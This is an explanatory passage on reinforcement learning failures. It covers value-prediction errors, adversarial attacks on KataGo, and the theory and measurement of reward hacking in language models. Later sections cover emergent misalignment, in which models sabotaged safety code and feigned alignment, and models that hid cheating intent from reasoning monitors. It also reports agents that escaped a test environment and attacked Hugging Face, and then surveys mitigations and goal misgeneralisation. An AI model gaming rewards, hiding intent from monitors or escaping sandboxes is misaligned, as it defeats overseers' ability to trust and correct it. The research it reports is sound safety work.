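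Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues showed in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) that this cancellation can occur even when training covers every state and action. They also proved that with a limited dataset, infinitely many wrong sets of values can make the training error exactly zero.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* illustrates this with an engine example. The policy keeps the engine when its mileage is low and replaces it when its mileage is high, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The data contain every combination of mileage and action except replacing at high mileage, so the network can assign any value to that combination. The survey sets this value 10 too high and solves for the other three predictions.

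| Mileage and action | In the data | True value | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | Yes | 5.34 | 13.53 | 8.18 |
| Low, replace | Yes | 4.31 | 11.67 | 7.36 |
| High, keep | Yes | 4.08 | 13.08 | 9.00 |
| High, replace | No | 4.31 | 14.31 | 10.00 |

The average TD error is zero for all three observed combinations, even though their predictions are between 7.36 and 9.00 too high. Keeping the engine at high mileage leads to the missing combination on the next step, whose prediction is 10 too high. The target is therefore 0.9 × 10 = 9 too high, and so is the prediction, which leaves no TD error. The other two errors arise in the same way. A transition with the missing combination would have revealed the error, because its prediction was 14.31 and its target would have been 11.67.

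Here the better action still has the higher prediction at both mileages, so a greedy owner would act correctly. If the missing value were instead 10 too low, the training error would still be zero, but the predictions at high mileage would be −4.92 for keeping the engine and −5.69 for replacing it, so the owner would keep an engine that needs replacing.

Training error can be large even when the predicted values are correct. The correct prediction for the slippery corridor is 8, but every trip returns 10 or 0, so the average squared error is 16, and no other prediction would lower it.

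### KataGo's confident mistakes

KataGo, an open-source Go program built like AlphaZero, plays far better than any human. It is rewarded for winning, which is what its users want. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a kind of position in which KataGo's value predictions are confidently wrong.

They trained an opponent, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo:

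1. The adversary started with random weights. It could query KataGo's network with any position but had no access to its weights.
2. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Training used only the adversary's own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
4. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo without search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search.

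The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules. The researchers blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The second adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against the version of KataGo with the passing rule and no search. It won 97.3% of games against the original version when KataGo used 4,096 search visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

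During most of a typical lost game, KataGo predicted with more than 99% confidence that it would win. The prediction often dropped sharply only one move before the capture. More search helped KataGo only somewhat, because its network also gave wrong values to most of the later positions in the search.

People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He beat Leela Zero, another strong program, when it was using 100,000 visits per move.

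In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved KataGo, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to see whether the network design caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all of these defences.

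| Defence | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | New trick without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine alternating rounds | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

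The defences worked against attacks KataGo had already faced. After the nine rounds, for example, it reliably beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. It did not learn a general rule for judging rings, although human beginners can learn one easily. The transformer also lost to ring attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which KataGo faces only an opponent with the same weakness. They did not test this by training without self-play.

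### Comparing predictions with returns

The most direct check of a value predictor is to let the controller act and compare each prediction with the return that follows. Nagarajan and colleagues stop training at regular intervals, run the current policy and average the difference over all N recorded steps:

overestimation = (1/N) Σₜ [Q(sₜ,aₜ) − Gₜ]

Value predictions must be compared with returns that use the same discount and reward scale as training. Many Atari systems clip each reward to between −1 and 1, so their predictions have to be compared with returns computed from the clipped rewards, not with the game score. A close match shows only that the network predicts its training reward well.

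When returns are random, small prediction errors take many trips to detect. The return from a trip down the slippery corridor has a standard deviation of 4. If the network predicts 9.5 when the true average is 8, the difference reaches twice the typical error of the measured average after about 28 trips. By the same standard, detecting an error of 0.1, which is enough to reverse the robot's choice of corridor, takes about 6,400 trips.

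An average can also hide errors that cancel. If half the predictions are 1 too high and the other half 1 too low, the formula gives 0. Engineers can group predictions by size and check whether each group is calibrated. For example, a Go program should win about 85% of the positions in which it predicts an 85% chance of winning. A calibrated predictor may still fail to distinguish between actions. If the robot uses its two original corridors equally often, predicting 8.05 for both is calibrated but does not show which one is better.

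The check needs complete returns, which long tasks may not provide. Nagarajan and colleagues cut off games after 30 minutes and used the network's last prediction for the rest of the return. This makes the check partly circular, but the circularity had little effect in their tests because discounting reduced the weight of the last prediction to below 0.005 for over 98% of the steps in such a game. With γ closer to 1, or with shorter recordings, the effect could be large.

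They also let the controller take a random action once in 1,000 steps. Without this, a policy could get stuck in a game such as *Breakout*, where the player has to press a button to launch each ball. The returns therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one whose values the network predicts.

The comparison has a larger gap for actions the controller rejects, because a robot that avoids a corridor gets no returns from it. Engineers can force the controller to take the rejected action once and then let it continue normally, but this may be slow or dangerous on a physical robot.

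The comparison also covers only the situations that occur during the test. In ordinary games against itself, KataGo's predictions were far more accurate than in the games it lost to the adversary. If one test game in 10,000 contained a losing position that KataGo rated as a 99% win, the average calibration would hardly change. An opponent who knows the weakness can produce such a position in almost every game.

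## Rewards that differ from the intended objective

A controller can predict its reward accurately, collect plenty of it and still fail at the task its designers intended. Suppose the delivery robot can cover the long corridor in two steps without a parcel but needs three with one. The reward depends only on reaching the beacon. If the robot leaves the parcel at the junction, its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.0, compared with 8.1 if it carries the parcel. A value network would be correct to predict 9.0 for the empty trip, even though that trip is worth nothing to the designers.

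Better predictions make this failure more common. Suppose the robot picks whichever of the two trips has the higher predicted value, and the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed. The designers value a trip with the parcel at 8.1.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Trips without the parcel | Average return | Average value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 8.6 | 3.6 |
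| 1 | 74% | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | Nearly 100% | 9.0 | 0.0 |

Reward hacking means getting high reward without achieving the intended objective. OpenAI described an example in 2016 from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress in the race. OpenAI's controller learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but the controller scored about 20% more than human players on average.

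### Definitions of reward hacking

Let R be the reward used in training and R\* the reward that would measure exactly what the designers want. J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π under R. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if the available policies include two, π₁ and π₂, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

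J_R(π₁) < J_R(π₂) and J_R\*(π₁) > J_R\*(π₂)

Carrying the parcel (π₁) and leaving it behind (π₂) are such a pair. If the parcel were bolted to the robot, the controller could choose only which of the two corridors to take. Both rewards rank the long corridor higher, so they would not be hackable. Whether a reward is safe to maximise therefore depends on what the controller can do.

Skalse and colleagues proved that unhackable pairs of rewards are rare. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. If the controller can use any policy, including random mixtures of actions, this is always possible unless the two rewards rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. When two rewards give different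 weights, some small change in behaviour will usually raise one return and lower the other.

Hackability concerns policy changes that could happen, whether or not training makes them. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies the same comparison to a change that training does make. An update from π to π′ induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under R and lowers it under R\*. When the robot switches from carrying parcels to leaving them, the return under R rises from 8.1 to 9.0 and the return under R\* falls from 8.1 to 0. A robot that left parcels behind from the start would not meet this definition, although its return under R\* would also be 0.

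Neither definition measures how much harm results. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) introduces two reference values for this purpose. The baseline value is what the designers would get if they deployed no controller. The orthogonal value is what they would get if the world followed a very simple course unrelated to their preferences, such as a random rearrangement of everything in it. Performance below the baseline is harmful, and it becomes more catastrophic as it approaches the orthogonal value.

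Suppose that without the robot, people would deliver the parcels by hand, at a value of 5 per trip, and that a randomly rearranged building would be worth −1,000. A robot that leaves the parcels behind has a value of 0, which is harmful because it is below the baseline of 5. But 0 is only 0.5% (5/1,005) of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value of −1,000. This definition does not depend on the cause of the harm, so a controller could also perform catastrophically because its predictions were wrong.

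### Reward models and over-optimisation

Designers cannot write a formula for a helpful answer. They instead show people pairs of answers and train a network, the reward model, to predict which one people choose. The standard model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(first answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the predicted chance that people choose the first answer is 73%. Once the reward model fits the recorded choices, its scores become the reward for training the policy.

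The reward model scores some answers higher than people would, and training moves the policy towards those answers. Later rewards can correct a value prediction that is too high, but not the reward model's mistakes, because the model's scores are the rewards.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised a policy against a small model, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell. They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which shows how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the original policy. When a program picks the best of n sampled answers, the gold score follows:

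gold score = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The peak was higher for reward models that were larger or trained on more choices.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Picking the best of 10 answers then gives a gold score of 0.83. The best of 150 gives 1.00, near the peak, and the best of 1,000 gives 0.95. The small model's score would not reveal this drop in quality between 150 and 1,000 answers.

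Researchers have found similar over-optimisation in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026, *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*). Rewards from programs also have gaps. Tests for computer code cover only some cases, and a program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem usually ignores the steps before it.

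### When a reward model treats means as ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward model that doesn't distinguish between these two reasons can be seriously wrong.

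Their example has three states, which could represent the delivery robot waiting, loading a parcel and delivering it. The reward is 0 for waiting, −1 for loading and 100 for delivering. After each delivery, the robot waits an average of 100 steps for the next parcel, but it can stay at the loading bay for any length of time. If it delivers every parcel, a cycle takes an average of 102 steps and the average reward is 99/102, or about 0.97, per step.

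Suppose people watch short clips and prefer a loading robot to a waiting one because a delivery will follow. The reward model learns to give loading a reward of 5 instead of −1. A robot that stays at the loading bay would then earn an average of 5 per step, compared with 105/102 = 1.03 for a robot that delivers. But the robot that stays never delivers anything, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible.

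More data does not correct this error. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people compare single steps and judge them by their long-term value, a reward model with unlimited data learns that value instead of the reward. In the delivery version, it would score loading 97 points and delivery 99 points above waiting. Longer clips would show more of the actual rewards, but the learned reward would still mix them with long-term value.

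The danger is greatest when the valuable event cannot happen often but the controller can stay in the state that leads to it. The proof that even a slight mixture causes severe failure covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem in more complex environments but acknowledge that real reward models are unlikely to mix reward and value in exactly the way they assume.

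### Errors that do no harm or speed up training

Some errors in the reward make almost no difference, and a few help. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied how policy gradient training distributes probability among possible answers. In the simplest case, each answer y has its own score in the softmax, and that score changes at the rate:

π(y) × [r(y) − V]

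V is the policy's average reward. An answer that is already common can therefore gain probability faster than a better but rarer one.

Suppose a language model gives a bad answer 89% of the time, a mediocre one 10% and an excellent one 1%, with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.06. The model's score for the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.044 and its score for the excellent one at 0.0094, so training first moves the model towards the mediocre answer. Shang and colleagues proved that it can stay there for an arbitrarily long time.

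If a faulty grader gives the mediocre answer 0, the average reward is 0.01. The excellent answer's score then rises at a rate of 0.0099, while the mediocre one's falls slightly. The error makes the reward less accurate but speeds up progress towards the best answer. Partial credit can therefore slow training when the original model produces partly correct answers much more often than fully correct ones.

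Errors usually do little harm if the mistaken reward is still below the policy's average, because the answer does not gain probability. Errors on very rare answers also have little effect for a while, but the proof's limit on how common such answers can be shrinks exponentially with training time. An exploit rare enough to ignore in a short run may become common in a longer one, so its rarity in the first samples does not guarantee safety.

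These findings affect how developers choose a reward model. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, is how often the model ranks a better answer above a worse one, and it weights all mistakes equally. Shang and colleagues weighted mistakes by how much they should affect training. Their measures usually predicted the trained language model's performance better than ranking accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory covers a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple policy, whereas the experiments used full language models.

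### Why capability can make the problem worse

A weak controller may never find the flaw in its reward. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that more capable models had become better at exploiting flaws in their tasks and rewards. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund et al., 2026) develops this idea into a formal argument about rewards that depend only on outcomes.

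A humanoid robot with a random policy falls over and does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward would do more harm because it is competent. It would use all its abilities to bring about an arbitrary state of the world, which probably would not suit people.

A real reward contains some information about what people want, but under the conditions of one proof, it would need an impractically large amount to avoid catastrophe. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so a million choices convey at most a million bits. The alternative in the proof's model is to limit what the controller can do, and the right limit gives results that are both safe and useful.

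The argument assumes that the reward stays fixed and that a controller with full knowledge of its environment chooses the policy that maximises that reward. Developers often notice an exploit and change the reward, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most published examples are harmless and fixable. A trained network may also pursue some other goal that matched the reward only in training. The proof shows what extreme optimisation would do but does not estimate how close current systems are to it.

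### Measurements on language models

Çağatan and Zhao tested language models in small grid worlds that compute two scores. The observed reward is the training signal, and the hidden reward measures the intended objective. The models received a text picture of the grid and a list of actions, but no description of the task. In one world, the shortest path crosses a cell that the designers want the controller to avoid, but crossing it is penalized only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini took this shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, and averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4.

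The boat-race world is less clear evidence of hacking. GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward repeatedly, which failed the task and earned an observed reward of only 9.4. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and scored higher on both observed reward (24.1) and hidden reward. When the researchers told another Qwen model to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so missing instructions explain part of the failure.

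The researchers also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. This widened the gap between the two scores. The models were already competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early, and they settled on it before trying the safer one. Neither encouraging exploration nor assigning credit more finely solved the problem.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. METR found that the models showed awareness that users did not want this and rejected such strategies when asked about them, so missing instructions do not explain every case. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a check or altering the function that evaluates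 the work.

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, announced a public comparison of how often models hack their rewards. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates, between 0.7% and 9.5%. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site, lists rates for individual models:

| Model | Developer | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
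| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The test used 25 scenarios. One failure in 25 would be 4%, so a failure rate of 0.8% implies repeated attempts at the same scenarios. The large differences between models suggest that developers can influence this behaviour, but 25 scenarios cover few of the loopholes a model may encounter in real work. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and keeps control over the results, although it also runs private evaluations for AI developers.

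### From cheating on code to wider misbehaviour

Learning to exploit one grader may also change how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or in synthetic training documents. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in coding environments from Anthropic's production training.

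The model learned to cheat and, without being trained to, also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary malicious people and pretend to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that one result was a weaker tool for detecting misalignment. Further training on human feedback made the model behave well in conversation, but the problem remained in programming tasks.

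Outside researchers could not repeat this experiment exactly because Anthropic's model and environments are private. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a version with open models, described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems that allowed three kinds of cheating, such as ending the program with a success code. Passing the tests earned four times as much reward as formatting the reasoning correctly.

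When the researchers described the cheats in the instructions and asked the models not to use them, all the models learned to cheat in most runs. When the researchers used about 70,000 synthetic documents instead, both Olmo models learned to cheat and neither GPT-OSS model did. In a third set of runs, the researchers combined the two methods by mistake. They then ran six tests of misaligned behaviour, including one that gave the model a chance to frame a colleague. The table shows results from some of the runs in which the models learned to cheat.

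| Source of the information | Model | Average over six tests | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% |
| Instructions | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Instructions | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |
| Both | Olmo 7B, two runs | 10.1%, 14.8% | 44%, 71% |
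| Both | GPT-OSS 20B | 2.3% | 0% |

This is only a partial replication, because the models cheated reliably but their wider misbehaviour varied greatly between models and tests. In the first documents run with Olmo 7B, the colleague test accounts for 65 of the 77 percentage points in the average. In the combined setting, GPT-OSS 120B became less misaligned. The researchers chose the version of each model from just after cheating peaked, and the rows for instructions come from the most misaligned runs.

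Cheating may not be the only cause of misalignment, because the synthetic documents raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not found this with its model. The researchers also trained comparison models in the same environments with the loopholes closed. In the documents setting, Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned than its comparison model. The difference was less certain for Olmo 7B, because its comparison model had also become slightly more misaligned.

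### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. But a later Fortune article, as relayed by the Romanian news site Financiarul, says the agents were trying to hide earlier cheating.

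The test's scoring rule may have encouraged agents to cheat. According to Financiarul, Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two co-authors examined how the test graded its agents. An agent that could not answer a question got the same failing score whether it admitted this or was caught cheating. Knox thinks this is probably one reason the agents cheated.

Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, and an agent that cannot solve the task has a probability q of cheating without detection. The expected scores are:

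admit failure: 0

cheat: q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

Cheating has a higher expected score than honesty whenever the agent has any chance of getting away with it. If that chance is one in 100, the expected score is 0.01 higher.

A penalty c for detected cheating changes the second expected score to q − (1 − q)c, which is positive only if q, the chance of escaping detection, is greater than c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. If the grader misses 95% of cheating, the penalty has to be at least 19 to remove the expected gain from cheating.

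Designers could also reward an admission of failure, but this can discourage effort. If success scores 1, an admission scores 0.2, and an honest attempt has a 10% chance of success, giving up has a higher expected score than trying.

The calculation shows what the scoring rule favours, but not why the agents acted as they did. A test score does not change a model's weights unless developers train on it. The rule could have affected the agents if earlier training had used similar scoring, or if they acted on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

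### Better graders

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. NIST, the US standards agency, advises developers to design training tasks carefully so that models do not learn unintended solutions. Golechha and colleagues trained comparison models with the loopholes closed. These models could not learn the three cheats, and Olmo 32B ended up clearly less misaligned than when it could cheat.

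Loopholes are hard to find before a model exploits them. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight recurring flaws from past incidents and presents BenchJack, a program that uses coding agents to search benchmarks for these flaws. According to Financiarul, developers now train models on tens of thousands of different exercises at once and rely on other models to monitor much of this work. A rising average score can therefore hide an exploit that no person has examined.

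A grader can also examine how the model reached its answer. OpenAI used a second language model to monitor its models' written reasoning, which often openly stated plans to cheat. But when OpenAI penalised such statements during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore recommends using the reasoning to detect cheating without strongly training on it.

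### Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

Another remedy keeps the new policy close to one that developers already trust. Training maximises:

E[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy multiplies each action's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose the reference policy leaves the parcel behind on 1% of trips, and the return is 9.0 for leaving it and 8.1 for taking it. Training raises the probability of leaving it to only 2.4% with a β of 1, but to 98.8% with a β of 0.1. The penalty limits useful changes just as much. If a legitimate shortcut that the reference policy takes on 1% of trips improved the return by 0.9, its probability would also rise to only 2.4% with a β of 1.

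The penalty's measured effects are modest. Golechha and colleagues tried values of β between 0 and 0.02 on all four models, and every model learned to cheat at most of these settings. Cheating appeared sooner with a smaller penalty. In a comparison of two runs, a larger penalty also made the model's written reasoning less faithful, so the model often cheated without mentioning it there. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, so it worked much like stopping training early.

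### Filtering experience

Opryshko and colleagues avoid the reference policy. Their method, Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), examines new experience before the controller learns from it:

1. The controller first trains on data without hacks. It learns to predict rewards and values from them.
2. When a new transition brings a reward that differs from the prediction, the program makes two copies of the controller. It trains one with the new transition and the other without it.
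3. It simulates how both copies would act and scores them with the original controller's reward and value predictions.
4. It adds the transition to the replay buffer only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one grid world, the controller should push a box upwards, but a faulty cell gives 5 points to a controller that goes down. With ordinary training, the controller learns to press the cell repeatedly. MCVL rejects these transitions because they lead to behaviour that scores lower under the earlier predictions. Across four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs each, MCVL performed about as well as a controller trained on the true reward.

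The method needs initial data without hacks, and most of the tests used an exact model of the environment to simulate the two copies. The method can also miss hacks that earn a familiar reward. If the delivery robot has learned to expect a reward of 10 at the beacon, an empty trip earns the same 10 and may not trigger a check. Even if it does, the empty trip may score higher under the earlier predictions because it is a faster route.

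### Discounting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that reduces the influence of rewards that seem unreliable. The method trains several value networks, collects several ratings of each action, and lowers the action's score when the networks or the raters disagree. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents in grid worlds than with nine other methods, and few safety violations even with noisy ratings.

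The three raters were simulated, so the result does not show how well the method would work with people. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with high uncertainty. The delivery robot's reward breaks this assumption because every trip to the beacon earns exactly 10. All the networks can therefore predict 9.0 for leaving the parcel behind, and lowering the estimate when their predictions differ would not change the robot's choice.

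### Permitting the hack during training

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a way to prevent the wider effects of cheating without stopping the cheating itself. In this method, called inoculation prompting, they told the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but misalignment in other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating made misalignment worse.

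The proposed explanation is that a model trained to cheat against its instructions learns to break rules in general. If the instructions permit the cheating, it breaks no rule, so the model learns less rule-breaking that could carry over to other situations.

Golechha and colleagues could not clearly confirm the benefit. They trained Olmo 7B with six versions of the instructions, ranging from forbidding cheating to asking for it. The model learned to cheat with all six, soonest when the instructions asked for it. The effect on misalignment was less clear than in Anthropic's study. These runs used a distance penalty of 0.02. Later runs suggested that misalignment would be higher without the penalty, and any difference between the instructions might then be easier to detect.

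## Policies that learn a different goal from the one rewarded

The delivery robot can learn to head for blue doors if the beacon always hangs on one during training. It could also learn to head for a red sign if the sign was beside the beacon in every training building. If the sign is beside a storeroom in a new building, a robot that learned this will take the best route to the storeroom and receive no reward.

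In goal misgeneralisation, a controller keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the rewarded one only in training. Unlike reward hacking, which brings high reward, goal misgeneralisation brings little reward once the two goals differ.

### Why training data cannot settle the goal

If the designers had rewarded the robot for reaching the sign instead of the beacon, every observation, action and reward in training would have been the same. With the same random choices, training would have produced the same network, so the weights cannot depend on which of the two the designers meant to reward.

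Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise this failure in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. Suppose an environment is ambiguous in this way, and pursuing the second objective scores very poorly on the first somewhere outside training. They prove that if a training method can produce any controller that is optimal in training, it can produce one that pursues the second objective in new situations. The result shows that the failure is possible, but not how likely it is, because real training methods favour some solutions over others.

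In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect networks to favour a substitute goal that depends on simpler features or offers more frequent signs of progress. For example, a large red sign in camera images may be easier to learn to detect than a faint radio signal. Any earlier training also matters, and so does the network's architecture, because it affects which features are easy to learn.

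### The coin, the maze and the keys

In early work, Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in small networks trained with PPO. They used video games in which a program generates new levels, so the controllers could not succeed by memorising a route.

In the first game, a character starts on the left and has to avoid monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it at random, the character generally ran past it to the end of the level.

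Measuring this failure requires a baseline, because a character running to the right often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million steps. The trained controller got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline controller got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained controller was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

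Langosco and colleagues trained a controller to move a mouse through mazes to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained new controllers with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner. Location no longer identified the cheese exactly, but the controllers still used it as a guide until the region was quite large.

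Another maze controller learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, but its training did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. When offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 attempts.

The third game rewarded the controller for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the controller collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys in the on-screen inventory. Here the substitute goal, collecting keys, was a step towards the reward, and the controller picked up keys more often than it opened chests.

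Langosco and colleagues also examined the critic in the coin game. It predicted high values near the wall at the end of the level, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference. When they made the wall passable, the character went through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. Because the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, correcting the critic alone might not correct the policy.

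### A wrong goal or a lost skill

A controller can also earn little reward in a new situation because it no longer acts competently. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two failures by comparing two explanations of a rollout τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ|R) p(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ|d) p(d)

The first probability is how likely the rollout would be if the controller were pursuing a reward function R, averaged over possible choices of R. The second is how likely the rollout would be under a fixed policy d, averaged over policies that need not pursue any goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and the first probability is higher than the second.

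They calculated both in a small grid world. When a controller went to the goal's old position, its movements were about eight million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Another controller had memorised one path and got stuck when it started elsewhere, and the method gave only a 7% probability that it was pursuing a goal. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

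Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, use a broader test that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. In the new setting, the system must fail at the intended task but succeed at another task that also fitted its training. It must also be capable of the intended task, which they provisionally define as needing only a little further tuning to do it well.

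The researchers' main example is a controller that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner program often demonstrated the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the controller still navigated past obstacles, but it pursued the wrong goal, following the partner and collecting repeated penalties. It did far worse than random movement, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. When the researchers instead flipped its view upside down, it lost its skill and got stuck near one spot.

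A controller can also create the new situation itself. In another of their tests, it earned rewards for collecting apples and penalties for colliding with monsters, and it could collect shields that destroyed the monsters. Training attempts lasted 25 steps, with monsters present for nearly all of that time. In attempts of 200 steps, the controller often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields it no longer needed, so it collected fewer apples. Training had rewarded apples but not shields, which was enough information to separate the two goals, but the distinction had too little effect on performance for the controller to learn it.

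A language model made a similar mistake without any change to its weights. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, with ten example dialogues in which questions about two unknown numbers came before the answer to a sum. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher output "What's 6?" before the answer.

The "goal" in these cases may be only the observer's description. Several descriptions may fit the same behaviour, and Shah and colleagues deliberately chose a definition that does not require a goal to exist inside the network. Researchers can still test a description by checking whether it predicts behaviour correctly. "Move right" and "move to the wall" both fitted the coin game until the researchers made the wall passable, after which only "move right" predicted what the character did. Such a test supports a forecast of behaviour but does not show how the network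 produces that behaviour.

These experiments also provide little evidence of how common the problem is. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce it.

### Preferences after training in stages

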